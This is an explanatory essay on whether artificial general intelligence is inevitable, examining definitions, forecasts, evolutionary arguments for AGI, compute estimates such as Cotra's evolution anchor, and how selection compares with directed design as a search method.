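# Is artificial general intelligence an inevitable outcome of current research?

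## What it means to call AGI inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across virtually all domains. Many people who work on AI believe that someone will eventually build one. They often argue that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can use theory and plan ahead, will probably succeed too. Others reply that nobody can say how to get from today's systems to a mind as general as a person's, so there is little basis for confidence that it will happen. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, partly because they set different standards for AGI and partly because "inevitable" can mean several things.

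### Where to set the bar

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) gave the definition above in a footnote to *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, to explain what they meant by "human-level AI". They added that they did not expect a machine to be exactly human-level at everything, since software was already superhuman in many fields. So the first AI to meet their definition will probably be far better than people at many things and merely adequate at the rest.

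The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more exacting definition, which the institute needed to put to a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records at predicting events). It requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must be able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

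Suppose a laboratory had a machine that could do the work of any lawyer, engineer or historian, but at ten times their wages. It would count as human-level AI under Shulman and Bostrom's definition, but the institute's panel would have to say that AGI did not exist yet. The panel would have to say the same about a cheap machine that its developer never put on sale. Conversely, a system that took over every office job might still be poor at some kind of thinking that people value but nobody pays for. It would meet the institute's definition and arguably fail Shulman and Bostrom's, though they don't specify whose interest makes something a "domain of interest" or which humans the machine has to match.

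The definition of AGI varies even within the institute's post. A footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that exceeds *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is higher than the 90th percentile, but it sets no limit on cost and does not require the system to cover every occupation.

Shifts like these can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two forecasts from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked it. The survey respondents' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for "full automation of labor". Technology alone can hardly explain the 69-year gap, because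 a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time it takes to deploy a technology and partly to the wording of the questions.

Other definitions allow partial credit. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains of cognition from the psychology of intelligence testing and scored AI models on each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with serious deficits in long-term memory. On this kind of scale, a system can be more than halfway to AGI and still lack an ability that every healthy child has.

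For the question of inevitability, Shulman and Bostrom's bar is the more useful one. Price and availability are matters for after the thing exists.

### Three claims under one word

Someone who calls AGI inevitable may be making any of three claims:

- **The possibility claim:** nothing in physics or mathematics prevents people from building AGI.
- **The eventuality claim:** someone will build AGI at some time, provided research effort does not stop.
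- **The trajectory claim:** continuing today's methods will lead to AGI without a new fundamental idea.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and each can be true while the next one down is false.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the debate by two political scientists, reports that in 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named two separate conditions for what he called "posthumanity". Superintelligence, meaning a machine well beyond the human level, has to be technologically feasible, and present trends in technology have to continue. He thought both were likely but neither was guaranteed.

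Shulman and Bostrom later described a world, which they call "Hard Intelligence", where the possibility claim is true but the eventuality claim could easily be false. In this world, workable algorithms for intelligence are rare, no smooth path of small improvements leads to them, and human brains arose by extraordinary luck. The existence of those brains shows that physics permits intelligence, but research could continue for as long as there are researchers without finding a design. Shulman and Bostrom are describing how hard the problem is for evolution, though, and engineers might find it easier. Engineers could also try to copy a brain in close detail instead of looking for a new design, so the possibility claim gives the eventuality claim some support but does not settle it.

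Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, held the eventuality claim but cared very little about the trajectory. He made his case in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as his first published piece on the subject. The central passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, begins "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Vinge wrote that human history would then reach a "singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Fisher and Severini quote him as saying that the technical process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted" and was also "not important".

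Vinge's claim would survive even if every AI method now in use stopped making progress, because he had not tied it to any method. A decade later, Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence and counted their number as a further reason for confidence. Two of the four enhance people and would not produce AGI: interfaces so intimate that a person and a computer together count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The outcome he was confident in was therefore a little broader than the building of a thinking machine, and it is a mistake to cite him as if the two were the same.

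The trajectory claim concerns today's methods, which start with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in text and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. Engineers train it on an enormous quantity of human writing. At each word, a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts every number in the direction that makes the word the human wrote more probable. After trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text sensibly, which takes a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning that no programmer wrote rules for. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts mathematics problems, programming jobs and other tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and further adjustments make the high-scoring kinds more frequent. Finally, developers run the network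 as an agent. An ordinary program gives it a goal, carries out the actions it writes, such as running a search or a piece of code, feeds the results back in, and repeats until the job is done.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model bases its forecast on something close to the trajectory claim. Sarma and colleagues describe models of this type as projecting when the available computing power will match an anchor point, typically an estimate of what the human brain computes. Cotra's median estimate was around 2050, and later updates with newer data moved it earlier. She gave probabilities rather than a guarantee. But a forecast of this form mostly treats the remaining distance to AGI as an amount of computation to be bought at a given price, so it largely leaves out the possibility that AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet.

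It is hard to say what would refute the trajectory claim, because it is unclear what counts as a "new fundamental idea". The best-known language models of 2020 had learned from text prediction and little else. Developers have since added tools and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which could be classed as fundamental ideas or as just engineering. If somebody fixes the long-term memory problem next year, believers in the claim will call the fix a continuation of the current approach, while doubters will call it the new idea that the approach lacked. Counting every later addition as "continuing today's methods" makes the trajectory claim true by definition.

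### No date, and a condition

A person can call AGI inevitable without saying when it will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 separates the question of whether AGI will arrive from the question of when. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% probability and a median year of 2047.

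Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and about 60% by 2065. This is weaker than saying that experts expect AGI by 2050. The results are rough because medians from separate questions do not multiply exactly. The 20% outside the experts' 80% includes cases where nobody ever builds AGI, where somebody builds it in 2110, and where it exists but the panel cannot agree that it does.

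The claim that AGI will arrive eventually has no deadline, so the passage of time can't refute it. In 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. Few people would say that it had arrived by 2023. That counts against his timing, and perhaps against his reliance on hardware, but not against the claim that it will arrive eventually. A proof that AGI is impossible would refute that claim. Without such a proof, the claim can only be judged indirectly, by how hard the problem looks and how good people are at solving problems of that sort.

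The claim also carries a condition, that research continues, which most forecasters simply assume.

### Who believes what

Fisher and Severini sort the debate differently. They call people "transformationalists" if they expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" if they doubt that it can or will. They divide both camps into strong and weak. The labels mostly reflect how far a person trusts long-range prediction, so they are easy to misread.

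Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge in 1983 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, are certain that a transformation will happen. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but argues that each technology builds on the last, so that the curves join into one unbroken exponential. He has called the Singularity our "destiny". Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think a transformation is likely but not certain. By 2005, Vinge had moved towards this view. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described the Singularity as "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic future he could see.

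Weak skeptics forecast the long run too, and draw a different curve. Theodore Modis, who has spent much of his career fitting S-curves, thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of one for an exponential. His own method has had its misses. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of people; the American figure has since reached about 92%. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that nobody can usefully predict technology that far ahead, or that shorter-range questions deserve the attention. So a strong skeptic need not believe that AGI is impossible, and may have no view on the matter. (Fisher and Severini also put John Searle here, who argued on principle against non-biological intelligence. That is a different position from Boden's, and the category would be cleaner without him.)

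The scheme concerns whether AI will transform society, so it does not match the three claims. A person could accept the eventuality claim and still expect society to absorb AGI slowly. The mismatch matters for the burden of proof that Fisher and Severini describe for transformationalists. They write that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Someone who holds only the eventuality claim does not need to argue this, because slower progress would also lead to AGI, but later.

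AGI's arrival does depend on research continuing, and falling research productivity gives skeptics a better argument than the one about exponentials. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years. If research effort stayed constant and yearly progress halved on that schedule, all future progress would add up to about 19 years' worth at today's rate (13 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If AGI required more progress than that, it would never arrive, even if research never stopped. Effort in AI has not been constant, and nobody knows whether progress towards AGI follows the economy-wide trend. But reaching AGI may require research to keep growing, not just to continue.

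Fisher and Severini conclude that these disputes are fundamentally philosophical and that science cannot prove answers to the underlying questions. That seems right about Kurzweil and Modis, who can each see his own curve in the same history. It seems less right about the trajectory claim, because people can and do measure whether networks keep gaining abilities as developers enlarge them and train them for longer.

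## The argument from evolution, in two versions

The most common argument for the eventuality claim is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. People have made this argument since about 1950, in versions that rest on quite different assumptions.

### From Turing to Chalmers

In the paper that introduced the "imitation game", his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it instead of programming an adult mind directly. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because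 survival of the fittest is a slow way to find out whether a change is an advantage, and because the experimenter doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation to turn up at random. Someone who can trace the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it".

Turing was comparing speeds. He did not argue that people could build a thinking machine *because* evolution had built thinking animals.

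Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Stanford, argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) that when people find a naturally evolved thing, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task". He reasoned that the number of ways to arrange a set of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts, so nobody can find a complicated device by trying every arrangement. Designers can instead work in stages, finding good subassemblies first and then combining them into larger units. The effort then grows exponentially only with the size of each stage, and roughly in proportion to the number of stages. He argued that evolution faces the same constraint as human technology, so anything it built must have been reachable in manageable steps.

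This argument has a gap, because steps that evolution could take with a planet full of animals and hundreds of millions of years may be unmanageable for a research laboratory.

Moravec believed the main thing missing was computing speed. He compared an image-processing routine on the PDP-10, the standard AI research computer of the time, with the human visual system, and estimated that the computer was 1.6 million times too slow. He thought electronics could close a roughly millionfold gap in ten years, and that human equivalence would perhaps follow in the next decade.

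An early reader, probably the AI pioneer John McCarthy (the file carries his initials but no signature), objected in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the ideas of the day might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. The reader also proposed a test. If speed were all that was missing, a slow computer should still reach the right answer, only later. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should have been able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model in about nine hours, so somebody should already have been able to demonstrate human-quality vision on a single picture. The reader also rejected as "simply false" Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known.

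Computing power passed a million-fold increase long ago without producing human-level intelligence. This counts against the programs people knew how to write in 1976, but it does not affect the inference from evolution.

The version that philosophers usually discuss comes from David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. It has two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

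Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters". By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a somewhat lower bar than AGI, and by "before long" he means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest, or a deliberate ban. With those definitions, the conclusion is very close to the eventuality claim, with a deadline of centuries added. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

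He listed four reasons a critic might give for thinking that people cannot repeat what evolution did. A superior intelligence might have intervened, some non-mechanical process might have helped, the history might be too complex for anyone to duplicate, or evolution might have needed enormous luck. In response, he added to both premises the qualifier that evolution produced human-level intelligence *mechanically and nonmiraculously*. Anyone who believes in intervention, non-mechanical processes or extraordinary luck now has to reject the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept.

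The qualifier doesn't settle much by itself, since it moves the disagreement about luck from one premise to the other. It also leaves one of the four replies unanswered, because a history can be wholly mechanical and free of miracles but still require far too much time and too many resources for anyone to repeat. Chalmers noted in passing that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the ability. For rerunning evolution, the shortage is enormous.

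### What an existence proof establishes

Moravec's favourite comparison was with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air can fly. People eventually flew too, and within a few decades their aircraft far outperformed birds. He thought early attempts, such as Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft, failed because their engines produced too little power for their weight, much as he thought AI lacked computing speed.

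Neuroscientists' inability to explain how the brain works is weaker evidence against AGI than it first appears. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes a similar argument that a skeptic could have made against powered flight. Birds could soar long distances without flapping, and nobody understood how they did that or how they steered without crashing. Evolution had needed billions of generations to produce them, so perhaps engineers would have to breed flying machines the same way, crashing each generation and adjusting the blueprints. This would have sounded sensible in 1900, but the Wright brothers flew in 1903. They had to solve control and stability for their own machine, but they didn't need to know how birds did it.

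The comparison makes AGI look more achievable than it should in another respect, though. Aircraft engineers copied one ability of birds, flight, and ignored the rest, such as landing on twigs, finding food and reproducing. A chess program is a good counterpart to an aeroplane, because it does one thing that brains do and does it better. AGI has to match people in virtually every cognitive domain, which is closer to building a machine that can do everything a bird does.

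Flight is also an example that people remember because it worked. Around 1998, the interviewer in *Hans Moravec* raised a less encouraging one, asking whether human-level intelligence in robots would be like fusion power, always thirty years off. Moravec had predicted in 1988 that robots would reach that level in forty years, and ten years later he was still saying forty. He replied that fusion now seemed only ten years away, since one kind of experimental machine had gone from 1% to over 30% of the conditions needed for net power since 1995. He thought the case for intelligence was clearer still, because every human being is a working example of it, whereas nobody observes small-scale controlled fusion in nature, so it might be astronomically difficult or even impossible.

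Nearly thirty years later nobody sells electricity from a fusion plant, although the Sun has been running on fusion for more than four billion years. The words "small-scale" and "controlled" matter here. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts from a volume of 1.4 × 10²⁷ cubic metres, or roughly a quarter of a watt per cubic metre. A resting human body gives off several thousand times more for its volume. A one-gigawatt power station that matched the Sun's average output per cubic metre would need nearly four cubic kilometres of fuel, without the Sun's gravity to hold it together. Anyone who inferred from the Sun that people could make hydrogen nuclei fuse was right, as the first hydrogen bomb proved in 1952. The inference to an affordable power station was much weaker, because fusion in the Sun works under conditions that engineers cannot reproduce.

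The brain is a better example than the Sun in the way Moravec had in mind. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence does not require an object the size of a star. But the brain grows from a genome that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers cannot easily reproduce that process, and a working brain does not prove that there is a shorter way to make one. The brain's existence is very strong evidence for the possibility claim. How much it supports the eventuality claim depends on what the search for a design requires and who is searching.

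### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that Moravec and Chalmers had run together. In the first, evolution's success serves only as a measure of how hard the problem is, and engineers may solve it however they like. It goes as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
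4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

"Non-hard" means, roughly, that most planets with life would evolve human-level intelligence. It rules out Shulman and Bostrom's "Hard Intelligence" world, where human brains arose by extraordinary luck. Whether most planets would is difficult to assess, because nobody would be around to ask the question on the planets where evolution failed.

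Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth, which carries the usual condition that research continues. They warn that the third premise, which introduces the engineers, can easily make the argument circular.

Evolution's success in producing a mind does not show that engineers will succeed too. Arguing that they will because they are cleverer than evolution assumes the point in question, which is whether human cleverness is enough to build a mind. Evolution had an entire planet and hundreds of millions of years, while engineers have theory and computers but much less time. Nobody can tell from evolution's success alone how these advantages balance, so confidence in the engineers has to come from other evidence.

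Someone who thinks AI researchers can solve even problems that evolution couldn't doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they already expect AGI whether or not intelligence was easy to evolve. The argument can only change the minds of people with moderate confidence in researchers, who trust them to solve problems that evolution can solve but are less sure about harder ones.

Turing's remark about tracing the cause of a weakness is the right kind of evidence because it gives a reason, independent of what evolution achieved, to expect experimenters to search better than evolution. Moravec's point about building in stages is less useful because it explains how evolution could have produced a complicated design, but not how long people would take to complete the same stages.

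Moravec later wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that the capacity of computers to handle information had been growing about ten million times faster than the capacity of nervous systems grew during evolution. This evidence also comes from outside the argument, but it concerns hardware. As McCarthy had pointed out (though the attribution is uncertain), a faster machine is only useful to somebody who knows what to run on it. Chalmers likewise thought in 2010 that the bottleneck was software and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

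### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom's second argument tries to avoid relying on human ingenuity. It keeps the first two premises and replaces the other two with the claim that people will soon be able to run genetic algorithms that do as much searching as natural selection did. A genetic algorithm imitates evolution by scoring a population of candidate designs, copying the best with random changes, and repeating. If evolution can produce intelligence without unusual luck, and engineers have enough computing power to repeat the process, they will produce intelligence even if they never understand it.

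An advantage of this version is that it can be quantified. Shulman and Bostrom begin by leaving out most of evolution. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, and they can count only the time since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. The 1976 comments on Moravec had already suggested that most of evolution's time went to the lower levels, perhaps even before sex evolved. Scoring the candidates usually takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm, and to score a candidate brain, the computer presumably has to run it while it develops, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons instead of animals.

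There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. Generously assuming that each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, gives a total of 10²⁴ neurons. Multiplying by ten to account for all other animals brings the estimate to 10²⁵.

Estimates of the computation needed to simulate a neuron, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), vary widely with the model used. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, needs 1.2 million. A model that divides each cell into many compartments needs 1,000 to 10,000 times more than the Hodgkin–Huxley model. A model that treats groups of neurons as units could need only 1/100 to 1/1,000 as much as the very simple model.

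Finally, the simulation has to cover a billion years in a single year, so it has to run a billion times faster than life. Multiplying the three inputs gives these results, with the last column converting the speed into the total number of operations (FLOP) over the year:

| Level of detail | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total for the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
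| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. To reach 10³¹, a simulation would have to perform only one operation per neuron about every 17 minutes. They may have applied the reduction for grouped neurons twice, though they don't show the steps.

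The slip slightly affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that another century of progress at the same rate would not close the gap. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. A century at that rate would bring the K computer's successor to almost exactly 10³¹ FLOPS, so their conclusion is only just true at their lower estimate. With the corrected figure of 10³⁴, it would take about 120 years to reach even the least demanding version.

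None of these figures includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Simulating it in microscopic detail would take an absurd amount of computation. Robots in the real world wouldn't need simulated physics, but they couldn't run faster than real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think important steps might take them millions of years. They think a simple artificial environment would probably be enough, and might even be better than a natural one if it rewarded abstract reasoning directly.

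The figures are also based on the assumption that engineers would copy evolution's wastefulness. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, as in the contest between parasites and immune systems. A genetic algorithm designed to produce intelligence could skip a lot of that. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that the savings would be many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they can say only that the number might be 5, 10 or 25. The second argument loses its main attraction with this much uncertainty, because engineers who need 25 orders of magnitude of savings are relying on cleverness again. Shulman and Bostrom fall back on the argument from problem difficulty.

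### Cotra's evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) later used the same kind of calculation in estimating how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods. Transformative meant, roughly, able to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This definition is based on economic effect, so a transformative model need not match people in every domain. Cotra used six biological comparisons, of which the "evolution anchor" required the most computation.

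She calculated her figure more simply than Shulman and Bostrom did. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time the typical ancestor was probably tiny, so she used the nematode, a very small worm, as her standard animal. A nematode's nervous system does perhaps 10,000 operations a second, and about 10²¹ of them might be alive at any moment. That makes 10²⁵ operations a second, and 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

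This is very close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. Their published low end would have been about 3 × 10³⁸. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Shulman and Bostrom count insects' neurons at one operation per second, while Cotra counts worms. With a slightly more detailed model of the neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's total would be a thousand times larger than Cotra's.

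Cotra acknowledged that the number was rough. She had spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any of the others and doubted that it was the best one to use. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and because simulating a very simple animal's DNA might take more computation than simulating its few nerve cells. It could be too high because engineers could use smaller populations and cleaner measures of success. She treated these errors as offsetting one another, which she admitted was "an easy fudge". Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, reviewed the criticisms and tried a different approach based on thermodynamics.

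The anchor is most useful as a rough upper bound. Cotra thought it very likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough. At the low end, her "lifetime anchor" counts only the computation one brain does between birth and age 32. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds does 10²⁴ in total, and she allowed about a thousand times more because machines learn less efficiently than children. Before that adjustment, the lifetime figure is 17 orders of magnitude smaller than the evolution figure.

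In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, attacked the whole approach. He objected mainly that a machine will not use computation the way biology does, so the amount biology used gives little idea of how much an engineer will need. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki summary of the dispute, adds that he thought new methods would probably bring AI sooner than the anchors implied. It also says he blamed Moravec's failed forecasts on estimating the computation needed to run a mind and leaving out the computation needed to train one. If there had to be an anchor for training, Yudkowsky put it somewhere between evolution, where good things eventually turn up by blind chance, and a human childhood, where an intelligent learner gets as much as it can out of its experience.

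That is a range of 17 orders of magnitude, so it hardly constrains anything, which seems to have been part of his point. This is a strong objection to using the anchor for dates, but a weaker one to using it as an upper limit, because the limit still holds if engineers can do things with less computation than biology.

The later evidence is mostly about Cotra's other inputs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a related model by Tom Davidson. Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the yearly growth in "effective compute", which combines the raw computation companies buy with improvements in their algorithms. This is a reason to bring Cotra's dates forward, but it doesn't test the 10⁴¹ estimate, since nobody has tried to rerun evolution.

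As of September 2025, the largest training run for which the research organisation Epoch AI had published an estimate was that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models have probably used more. Cotra's figure for rerunning evolution is 200 trillion (2 × 10¹⁴) times larger. If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach that figure in about 20 years (5²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴), which would put a rerun of evolution in 2046. A rerun with the most detailed neurons in the table would take until about 2061.

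Growth of this kind would become unaffordable long before these dates, so they are not forecasts. Suppose that a run of Grok 4's size cost only $100 million, and that the price of computation halved every year, much faster than the rate Shulman and Bostrom reported. A run of 10⁴¹ FLOP in 2046 would still cost more than 100 times what the world economy now produces in a year. Engineers who want AGI in this century will have to find a method that needs far less computation than evolution did.

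### Have engineers already found a cheaper route?

A believer in AGI can reply that today's models provide the independent evidence that Shulman and Bostrom's third premise requires. The models converse, write programs and solve difficult mathematics problems. Until recently, only evolved brains could do any of this, and the models learned to do it with roughly one 200-trillionth of evolution's computation. They are not yet AGI, and assuming that the remaining abilities will take equally little computation would beg the question. Still, if somebody in 2012 had asked for such evidence, a machine that could do these things with so little computation would have been a very good candidate.

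However, the models did not start where evolution started. They learn from text written by people with evolved brains, and that text already contains languages, proofs, explanations, working programs and records of people changing their minds. A student can learn calculus from a textbook in a year, but that doesn't mean Newton and Leibniz could have invented it in a year. Similarly, when a network learns to reason from human examples, we may learn how much computation it takes to copy intelligence, but rather little about how much it takes to originate it. If the total for Grok 4 includes its share of the computation that produced the brains behind its training data, it goes back up to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the training run is a negligible part of it.

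Turing saw why this inheritance is so valuable. He pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to discover a poem this way would receive a blow for each wrong guess. Turing's machine therefore needed another channel, and he suggested language. Natural selection provides only rewards and punishments, in the form of offspring and death. But each time a language model fails to predict a word, it is corrected with the word a person actually wrote. Cotra notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which she calculates would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read.

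This seems right as an objection to the comparison with evolution. The models took little compute to train, but that does not show that engineers could have found intelligence without an example to work from, so the raw numbers support the third premise less than they seem to.

As an objection to AGI, this point is much weaker, because the text already exists and nobody has to produce it again. Shulman and Bostrom accepted that engineers could skip the evolution of cellular energy because they could use electricity instead. Engineers can likewise skip the origin of language because they can use existing text. If AGI does come from human data, the developers' head start will not matter to the people it affects.

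This reply changes the argument, though. The original version was that evolution produced general intelligence without help, so engineers, who are better equipped, should be able to do it too. The revised version is that evolution produced creatures who wrote a great deal down, and engineers can learn from the record. That may well be a better argument, but it depends on what the record contains, which we can't determine by comparing engineers with natural selection.

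Some of what people inherit may never have been written down. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with an intuitive grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. She also thinks that evolution may have selected for the ability to learn complicated new skills efficiently over months or years, and that a model may have to acquire this ability before it can transform the economy. People use this ability without being able to describe how, so a model could read every account of an apprenticeship ever written and still be slow to learn a trade. GPT-3 was trained on 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, which doesn't suggest that it had learned to learn efficiently.

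Believers can answer that machines do not learn only from text. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned to beat strong players largely by playing against itself, over what Cotra puts at about 200 lifetimes of experience, and developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models too. Machines do discover things for themselves in this way. But a game provides a quick and exact score, which most of life does not, and language models have already learned from human writing before their reinforcement learning begins. Nobody has yet produced anything like general reasoning in a system trained without human data.

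The small size of the genome offers some encouragement. Everything that evolution passes on to a newborn through DNA fits into about 750 megabytes, much less than the text used to train GPT-3. If the written record leaves out something about how to learn, the inherited part of what is missing cannot be very long. Cotra built one of her anchors on this idea and arrived at about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which is tens of millions of times less computation than evolution but still millions of times more than Grok 4. She was sceptical of this anchor because she thought that if the hard part of learning were that compact, researchers should have had more success by 2020 in training small systems to pick up new games quickly. Even compact information can also take a very long time to find. Evolution took some 600 million years to produce those 750 megabytes, and how long engineers would need to find the missing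 part depends on how much better they are at searching than evolution.

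## Whether directed design beats random search

Directing a search can save an enormous amount of effort, but only on some problems, and natural selection already achieves much of that saving. Evolution is not a random search, although people often reduce the case for engineers to the claim that it is and that directed design therefore beats it.

### Four ways to search

Every search has a search space, the set of candidates it could try, such as all genomes of a certain length or all settings of a neural network's adjustable numbers. It also has an objective, a rule that scores each candidate. Biologists call the score fitness, and for an animal it is roughly the number of surviving offspring. The search space and objective together form a fitness landscape, in which each candidate is a place, its score is the height of the ground there, and its neighbours are the candidates that differ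 from it by one small change. The goal is to find high ground, but usually the only way to learn a candidate's height is to test it.

Random search tries candidates without using the results of earlier tries. Natural selection also makes undirected changes, but better variants leave more copies, so later changes tend to build on them. Gradient descent calculates which changes would reduce a measure of error, then takes a small step in that direction. Human designers use gradients where they have them, but they also use theory and foresight. They can accept a worse design for a while because they expect it to lead to a better one, or decide that they have been searching the wrong set of designs.

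Evolution combines random mutation with selection, which is not random. Mutation is random in the sense that an animal's needs do not influence which mutations it gets. Adding selection speeds up the search far more than most people would guess.

### A hidden string of 100 bits

Suppose somebody hides a string of 100 ones and zeros. A searcher can submit any string and learn how many of its bits are correct.

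Random search ignores the scores, so it needs about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses on average, or 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion guesses a second, that would take 40 trillion years.

A search with selection starts with any string, makes a copy in which each bit has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping, keeps whichever scores better, and repeats. If *i* bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy corrects one of them and changes nothing else is about *i*/(100*e*), where *e* is 2.718. The expected wait for the next improvement is therefore about 100*e*/*i* guesses. Adding up the waits as *i* falls from 100 to 1 gives roughly *e* × *n* × ln *n*, which for *n* = 100 is about 1,250 guesses. The true average is a little lower, because a random string starts with about half its bits correct. The mutations are as undirected as the guesses in the random search, so the whole saving comes from keeping the better string.

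A person who understands the scoring can do better by flipping one bit at a time and keeping whichever version scores higher. That takes at most 101 guesses, one for the starting string and one for each bit. A mathematician could flip overlapping groups of bits and work out the individual values from the total scores. Results on a similar puzzle about weighing coins suggest that about 30 guesses would be enough. Nobody could reliably find the string in fewer than 15, because each score is between 0 and 100 and so carries less than seven bits of information.

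Directed design does beat random search, but the relevant comparison is with selection. Selection beats random search by a factor of about 10²⁷ here, while careful design beats selection by a factor of 12, or perhaps 40.

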